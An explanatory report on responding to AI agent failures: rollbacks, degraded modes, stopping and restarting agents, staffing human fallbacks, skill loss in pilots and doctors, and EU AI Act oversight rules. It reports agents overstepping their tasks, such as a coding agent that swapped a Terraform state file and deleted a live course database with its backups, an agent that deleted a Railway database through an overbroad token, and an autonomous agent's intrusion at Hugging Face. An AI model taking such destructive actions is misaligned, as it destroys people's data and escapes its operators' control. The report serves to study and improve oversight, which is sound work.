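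According to the news outlet The Record, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had closed the route the agent used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords and tokens, and was working with outside forensic specialists. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

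Hugging Face needed to know how the agent had got in, because rebuilt machines with the same opening would still have been vulnerable. It could close the opening and rebuild the machines without knowing whose agent it was or why it had attacked. Reactor designers similarly distinguished what operators need to know from what they don't when a steam generator tube bursts.

### A cleanup that deleted the wrong system

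Restoring software can fail if the record of what exists is wrong. The programmer Alexey Grigorev lost an online course platform this way in February 2026. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), covers both the loss and the recovery.

Grigorev was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to set up a new website. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create them again. He stopped it when he saw a suspiciously long list of new items.

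He then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed having Terraform delete everything listed in the state file, since Terraform had created the duplicates. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

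| Time | Recovery |
|---|---|
| About 11 p.m. | Grigorev finds the platform down and no backups on his screen. |
| About midnight | He pays for faster support from Amazon, his cloud provider. |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Amazon finds a backup that he cannot see. |
| 1 to 2 a.m. | Support staff call him and pass the case to an internal team. |
| About 10 p.m. | Amazon has restored the backup, and the platform comes back online. |

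Grigorev checked that the main table of students' answers held 1,943,200 rows and that their homework was visible. He revoked the agent's permission to run commands only after Amazon had restored the backup. Under the six steps, he would have revoked it first, so the agent could not have damaged anything else during the 24-hour recovery.

The Terraform deletion command worked as designed, but with the wrong state file. Knight's technicians also did something reasonable, but their servers were not in the state they seem to have assumed. Before a rollback or cleanup, someone should therefore compare the list of planned changes with what is actually running. In Grigorev's case, seeing a database with two and a half years of coursework on that list would have been reason enough to stop the command, even if nobody knew why it was there.

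He has since kept backups outside Terraform's control and moved the state file to shared storage. Every night, a program builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes and shows that the backup can be restored. The query would not reveal that an agent had changed students' marks, because the number of rows would stay the same.

### What a rollback cannot undo

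A rollback changes only the company's own systems. Whatever the agent has sent elsewhere stays there, and people have to deal with it separately.

| What the agent did | What restoring the software achieves | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Made a payment | It may erase the record of the payment | Ask the bank or recipient to return the money |
| Disclosed a password | Nothing | Replace the password and check who has used it |
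| Disclosed medical records | Nothing | Tell the patients, and ask recipients to delete their copies |
| Sent a wrong message | Nothing | Send a correction and find out who has acted on the message |
| Bought shares | Nothing | Sell them at whatever price the market offers |

A rollback can cause a system to repeat an action. Suppose an agent correctly pays 40 suppliers at noon, and engineers later restore the 10 a.m. database because of a different fault. The restored database lists the 40 invoices as unpaid, and the system will pay them a second time unless someone first compares the database with the bank's records.

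The same problem affects AI in industrial control. If a faulty program has overfilled a tank, the tank will still be too full when operators restore yesterday's program. They have to check that the old settings suit the plant's current state, and may have to drain the tank by hand before starting the restored program.

Companies can make some actions reversible by delaying them. In April 2026, an AI agent trying to fix an unrelated problem deleted a live database at the cloud provider Railway, using an access token that covered the customer's whole account. Abdelwahab reports Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When people deleted data through Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours so that they could change their minds, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it at once.

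The backups also disappeared from the customer's screen. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway's first messages suggested neither the database nor its backups could be recovered. But Railway recovered the data, and now applies the 48-hour delay to the programming interface as well.

Grigorev's screen had been wrong in the same way. In both cases the provider still held a copy that the customer could not see, so a customer should ask the provider before treating data as lost. A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it does not suit every action. For example, a company cannot hold back wages for two days and may need to remove leaked personal data immediately.

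### Degraded modes for an AI service

A company may not want to switch an agent off every time something looks wrong. It can choose from several degraded modes, and each has its own cost:

| Mode | Possible trigger | Lost service | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Data or settings change without explanation | People have to make every change themselves | The agent can still disclose what it reads, or give bad advice |
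| Human approval | An action is irreversible, or the agent is making far more changes than usual | Speed | Requests pile up, and reviewers accept them without checking |
| Fewer tools | One tool has caused damage, or the system it controls is failing | Any task that needs the missing tools | The agent can still do harm with the tools it has left |
| A weaker model | A request falls into a risky category, or the main model fails its checks | Quality on difficult tasks | More mistakes, with the same access as before |
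| No AI | Results fall below a safety limit, or nobody can tell what the agent is changing | Everything that only the agent did | Staff may be slow or out of practice |

CISA's example of read-only access is a program that predicts when factory equipment will need maintenance. It can read the plant's data and recommend a repair, but it cannot change how the plant runs. CISA also prefers designs where the plant sends out only the data the program needs, so the program has no permanent connection into the plant. This removes a route for attackers, although a wrong recommendation may still lead people to shut down a healthy machine.

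Human approval works only if reviewers can keep up with the agent. If a reviewer takes two minutes over each change, one person can check 30 an hour, and Bun's busiest hour would have needed 24 reviewers. The company can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and let the agent make other changes on a separate copy. Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the agent. Grigorev could have stopped the deletion, but he relied on the agent's explanation and did not look at a list of what would be deleted.

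Giving an agent fewer tools prevents actions that the remaining tools cannot perform, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. If the set includes a tool for changing prices, for instance, the agent can set every price to zero. Abdelwahab's claim that with Railway's fixed set of tools for agents, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

Switching to a weaker model lets a company keep serving most requests normally. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model based on the request itself, without waiting for a fault. But a user whose harmless request triggers the safeguard gets a less capable answer, and a company that relies on the stronger model may find that a task fails for no obvious reason. It helps to tell the user which model answered.

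When the cause is unknown, limiting what the agent can do is usually safer than changing the model. The database at Railway was exposed because the token allowed far more than the task required, and a weaker model with the same token could have deleted it too. Changing the model also does not help if the fault is in the data or instructions that both models receive.

The last mode needs a system or a person that can do the work without AI. CISA advises operators of industrial plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to add ways of bypassing or replacing the AI to their emergency procedures. It also says AI systems should "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations. Bainbridge's objection to graceful failure applies here, so the change of mode should be obvious to the people running the service. CISA's guidance is voluntary and includes no data on how well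 these measures work.

Dai and colleagues would give an AI system more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person to take charge. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this approach on a running service. For example, if an agent deletes more than 50 customer records in a minute, a program could remove its write access and call the database engineer on duty. The rule would work even if nobody knew why the agent was deleting records, and the engineer could restore access within minutes if the deletions turned out to be a planned cleanup.

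### Stopping too late and restarting too soon

People may fail to stop an agent even when they have the means. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, study this with a method from safety engineering. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits. A controller, here a person, acts on the system, receives information about it and relies on a mental picture of how it works. STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, looks for four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the action of stopping an agent, they would be:

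- Nobody stops it.
- Someone stops it when it should have continued, for example halfway through moving a database.
- Someone stops it too late.
- Someone stops it for the wrong length of time, for example by restarting it before the damage is repaired.

Barrett and colleagues suggest several reasons for such mistakes. The person may underestimate the AI's capabilities or not realise that its circumstances have changed, or the AI may act faster than the person can respond. At Knight, conventional software made about 1,500 trades a second, so a person who took one minute to decide was about 90,000 trades behind. An automatic limit can act during this delay if it is based on a quantity that people have chosen beforehand, much as runtime assurance does for a machine.

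People may also be unwilling to stop the AI even when they see that they should. A company may depend on the system for its income, or managers may have staked their reputations on it. Degraded modes can help, because a manager who would hesitate to close the whole service may agree to an hour of read-only access. The company can also decide in advance who may stop the agent and promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm.

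Controls can also weaken gradually. People may relax the rules because nothing has gone wrong for a while, or keep a mental picture that no longer matches the system. Barrett and colleagues, following Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, warn against fixing only the event that set off an accident. Knight had done this after an incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, the company corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

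Barrett and colleagues applied their framework to one invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. They left out interactions between agents, so their list does not cover a project like the Bun translation, where one agent can spoil another's work. A company running many agents would also have to check that stopping one does not leave the others waiting for it or acting on its half-finished changes.

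Restarting an agent requires as much care as stopping it. A company can first give the agent read-only access, then let it make changes that a person approves, and finally let it make changes alone. At each stage, the core functions should pass their checks for a set period. If the investigation has not found the cause by then, the company may still restart the agent, but it should keep requiring approval for any action that a rollback could not reverse.

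## Staffing, exercising and leaving the human fallback

A company that switches off a faulty AI needs people with the current skills, working tools and authority to take over the AI's work. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but it protects them only if they keep enough staff and those staff practise working without the AI.

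Shelby calls a fallback fictional if it relies on a manual process that the company has closed or let decay. If a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a learned model and then retires the rules, its risk register may still list an alternative that nobody could run. An AI customer-service assistant is less of a worry while a staffed call centre can take over its work. If managers cut the call centre because the assistant works well, they remove the fallback even though the AI hasn't changed.

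Shelby writes mainly about British financial firms. The framework uses invented examples and does not measure how many fallbacks are fictional. A company can check whether its own fallbacks are fictional by asking a few specific questions.

### Auditing the fallback

Take an invented health insurer whose AI decides 10,000 requests for treatment a day. According to its continuity plan, trained reviewers will take over if the AI fails. An auditor might find the following:

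| Question | Evidence to ask for | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes over? | A rota with names and deputies for every shift | 40 trained reviewers, but no deputy for the manager who activates the plan |
| Within what time? | The measured time from losing the AI to the first correct decision | 50 minutes, mostly spent resetting expired passwords |
| With which tools? | A test with the AI provider's services cut off | The reviewers' search tool fails because it uses the same AI |
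| For how long? | A rota that allows for rest and illness | Two days |
| At what volume? | Correct decisions per person per day, without AI | 50 |
| When did staff last demonstrate this? | Dated results, including failures | 14 months ago, with a week's notice |

The search tool is the most serious finding because it makes the fallback depend on the component that failed. An agency's promise of temporary staff can have a similar weakness. If several insurers use the same AI provider, they may all call the agency on the same morning if that provider fails.

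The auditor should also ask what would make the company start the fallback. An AI's answers may get worse while it still responds promptly, perhaps because its provider has changed the model. Shelby recommends testing it on cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors are too many. Suppose the insurer's AI normally gets 2 percent of such cases wrong, and staff give it 100 of them a day. If they start the fallback on any day with seven or more errors, they will have a false alarm about once every eight months. If the error rate rises to 10 percent, they will have an 88 percent chance of catching it each day.

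### How much skill people lose

Studies of pilots give some support to Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

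The researchers tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could show which skills were weak but not that automation had weakened them.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared 126 airline pilots on a manual instrument approach. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This is stronger evidence that practice matters, although the groups also differed in other ways, such as the aircraft they flew. The studies may not conflict, because a pilot may fly less precisely than before and still fly safely.

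The most widely discussed study of skill loss with AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the examinations without AI in the three months before and after its introduction:

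| | Before AI | After AI, without its help |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

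The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in people over 60, but more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The drop in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, but these adjustments cannot account for every difference between the patients.

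The examinations with AI also make the drop harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, compared with 28.4 percent of examinations without AI a few months earlier. If the only change was that doctors had become worse at working alone, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the earlier rate. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, or doctors searched less carefully even when the AI was on. The difference could also be due to chance.

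*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since reported a different result from Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

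| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI, but there could still have been a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so their results add little. The measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres, which doctors may be more likely to miss.

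Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days. An outage at a company would be closer to the Polish situation, because staff would have worked with AI the day before. The Norwegian doctors averaged well over 100 examinations after AI was removed, so a dip in the first few would hardly show in their results.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

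The evidence therefore does not support a standard figure for how fast people lose skills. A company has to test its own staff, and ordinary records may not be enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one, a clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each across the two periods combined. A clinic could learn more about each doctor by testing them on recorded examinations in which experts have already found the growths.

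### What 40 people can handle

The insurer's 40 reviewers can each decide 50 requests a day, or 2,000 in total, which is 20 percent of the normal 10,000. Sustaining that rate requires all 40 to work every day. If each works five days a week, the average is about 1,430 a day, or 14 percent.

Managers therefore have to choose which requests to leave. Suppose all 40 reviewers work through a five-day outage, and a normal day's requests divide as follows:

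| Type of request | Arriving per day | Decided per day | Waiting after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, such as cancer treatment | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Can wait a few days | 3,500 | 500 | 15,000 |
| Can wait several weeks | 5,000 | 0 | 25,000 |

The reviewers can protect urgent patients, but within a few days many of the 15,000 requests in the second row will have waited too long. If the AI can decide 12,000 requests a day when it returns, it needs 20 days to clear the backlog of 40,000, because new requests keep arriving.

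Someone also has to identify the urgent requests. If the AI normally does this, reviewers might need half a minute per request to do it by hand. Sorting 10,000 requests would take 83 hours, the full working day of more than ten reviewers. The remaining reviewers could decide about 1,480 requests, slightly fewer than the number of urgent ones. Sorting would be much faster if doctors marked urgent requests on the form, although some would mark too many.

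The insurer could also use a simple rule to approve certain cheap, low-risk treatments automatically. It would pay for some unnecessary treatment, but patients would not have to wait. Asking reviewers to double their speed would be worse, because they would have less time to notice mistakes when nobody is checking their work.

If urgent requests rose to 3,000 a day, the insurer would need 60 reviewers on duty. With fewer, it would have no adequate fallback for those requests. It should therefore plan for the busiest outage it might face, because demand can surge during an outage, as it did for Waymo's remote staff.

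### Exercises and pass criteria

An exercise should recreate the conditions that make a real failure hard to handle, without putting patients at risk. The organisers can begin by moving a random 500 requests from the AI to reviewers. The AI also decides these requests in the background, hidden from the reviewers, so the organisers can compare the two sets of decisions. Later exercises can move all the AI's work to reviewers for a few hours. A few people who know about the exercise should be able to end it immediately.

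The insurer might use these exercises:

| Exercise | What the organisers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced loss of automation | Cut off the AI and every tool that uses the same provider, on an ordinary working day | First correct decision within 30 minutes, and every urgent request decided within four hours |
| False readings | Feed wrong AI decisions into a copy of the system while its status screen stays green | Staff question the screen and start the fallback within an hour, without a hint |
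| Missing experts | Forbid the three people who know the system best to help | The others meet the same time limits and accuracy |
| Long duration | Run the fallback for five days, including nights and a weekend | No urgent request lost between shifts, rest limits kept, and accuracy on day five within 2 percentage points of day one |

The organisers should set these criteria before the exercise, or they may be tempted to call a slow response acceptable because everyone worked hard. They should also check the decisions, since a reviewer can reach 50 decisions a day by approving everything.

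A small exercise can show that a fallback is bad, but passing one is only weak evidence that the fallback is good. If reviewers make no serious errors in 50 requests, their true error rate could still be almost 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They would need to handle about 300 requests without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

If only 28 of the 40 reviewers are available and able to work, the insurer should plan on 1,400 requests a day until it has shown that it can handle more. In this example, 1,400 a day would not cover the urgent requests, so the insurer would have to train more people or cut the number of requests that need a person.

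Reviewers can practice between exercises by regularly working without AI. If each reviewer did so one day in five, eight people would decide 400 requests by hand each day, or 4 percent of the total. Managers could also use this work to measure speed and accuracy regularly. This practice may not be enough to preserve skills, because the Polish doctors also worked without AI on some days. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to skill loss. The insurer would still need surprise exercises, because reviewers can prepare for a scheduled day without AI.

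### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, but companies do not yet have to meet them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to the following dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

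A system already in use before the date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements for machinery, including many robots, into separate rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendments did not change the wording of the articles on oversight and robustness. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current law, requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

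*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require such plans. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or when it operates outside set limits.

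A stop of this kind may be safe for the AI but still leave thousands of patients without a decision. Neither article requires the insurer to show that people could continue the service, or how many requests they could handle. The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closer to a staffing rule by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer might meet this requirement with a few capable supervisors who could not decide 1,500 urgent requests themselves.

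The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on the requirements is to follow and may clarify how to apply these articles.

Financial rules already require more. Shelby explains that British regulators require firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties on financial firms since January 2025. These rules apply to services that depend on AI just as they do to services that depend on a database.

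The AI Act can also force a company to use its fallback. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, organisations must suspend a high-risk system and notify the provider and the authorities if using it may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The insurer would then need its reviewers even though the AI still worked.

### Deciding to restore the automation

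Suppose the insurer's AI begins to mix up patients' records in 5 percent of requests. The insurer switches it off, and the reviewers take over. Two days later the AI passes its tests again, but nobody knows why it failed. The insurer may never find out, because an outside provider owns the model and may have changed it without notice.

Before restoring it, the person in charge needs to know:

- Which requests the reviewers have decided, including any that they recorded only on paper. Otherwise the AI may decide them again.
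- What the AI will do first. If the whole backlog reaches it at once, any remaining fault will affect thousands of patients before anyone checks a decision.
- How staff would notice that the fault had returned, and how quickly they could stop the AI.
- Whether enough rested reviewers are available to take over again.

Starting the fallback should be easier than ending it. Any reviewer who sees two patients' records mixed up should be able to stop the AI. The head of operations should be able to restart it only if a medical safety officer who is not responsible for the backlog agrees. Both officials need deputies, because a failure may happen at night. The AI provider can report that its model is working but does not know what is waiting in the insurer's queue.

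Keeping the AI off also harms people. Suppose engineers expect to take three more days to find the cause. Each day, the reviewers leave 3,000 fairly urgent requests undecided, and about 1 in 1,000 of these delays seriously harms someone. Waiting would then seriously harm about nine people.

If the insurer restarts now, there may be a 20 percent chance that the fault returns. It would again affect 5 percent of requests, and perhaps 1 in 20 of those errors would cause serious harm. The expected harm depends on how quickly someone notices:

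| Time until someone notices | Expected number of people seriously harmed |
|---|---|
| One hour | 0.2 |
| One day | 5 |
| One week | 35 |

With these invented numbers, restarting is better than waiting if staff would notice the fault within about 43 hours. They can look for it by checking a random sample of decisions. If the fault has returned, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one mixed-up record. Ten reviewers could check that many in about an hour while the other 30 continued with the urgent requests. A single mix-up would be enough reason to switch the AI off again, because this error should never happen.

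Restarting without knowing the cause is therefore defensible when staff can detect a recurrence early, stop it and correct most of the damage. It is much harder to defend when an AI controls a chemical reactor, where one wrong command might cause an explosion before anyone could respond. In that case, operators should keep the AI off until they know the cause or a separate, tested limit can block the dangerous command.

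If the insurer's fault returns, the 20 percent estimate was probably too low, and a third attempt needs new evidence. Managers should agree on this rule before the first restart, because pressure to try again will grow with the backlog. Meanwhile, they could let the AI decide only requests that can wait several weeks, and hold each decision for a day so reviewers can check a sample before patients receive the answer.
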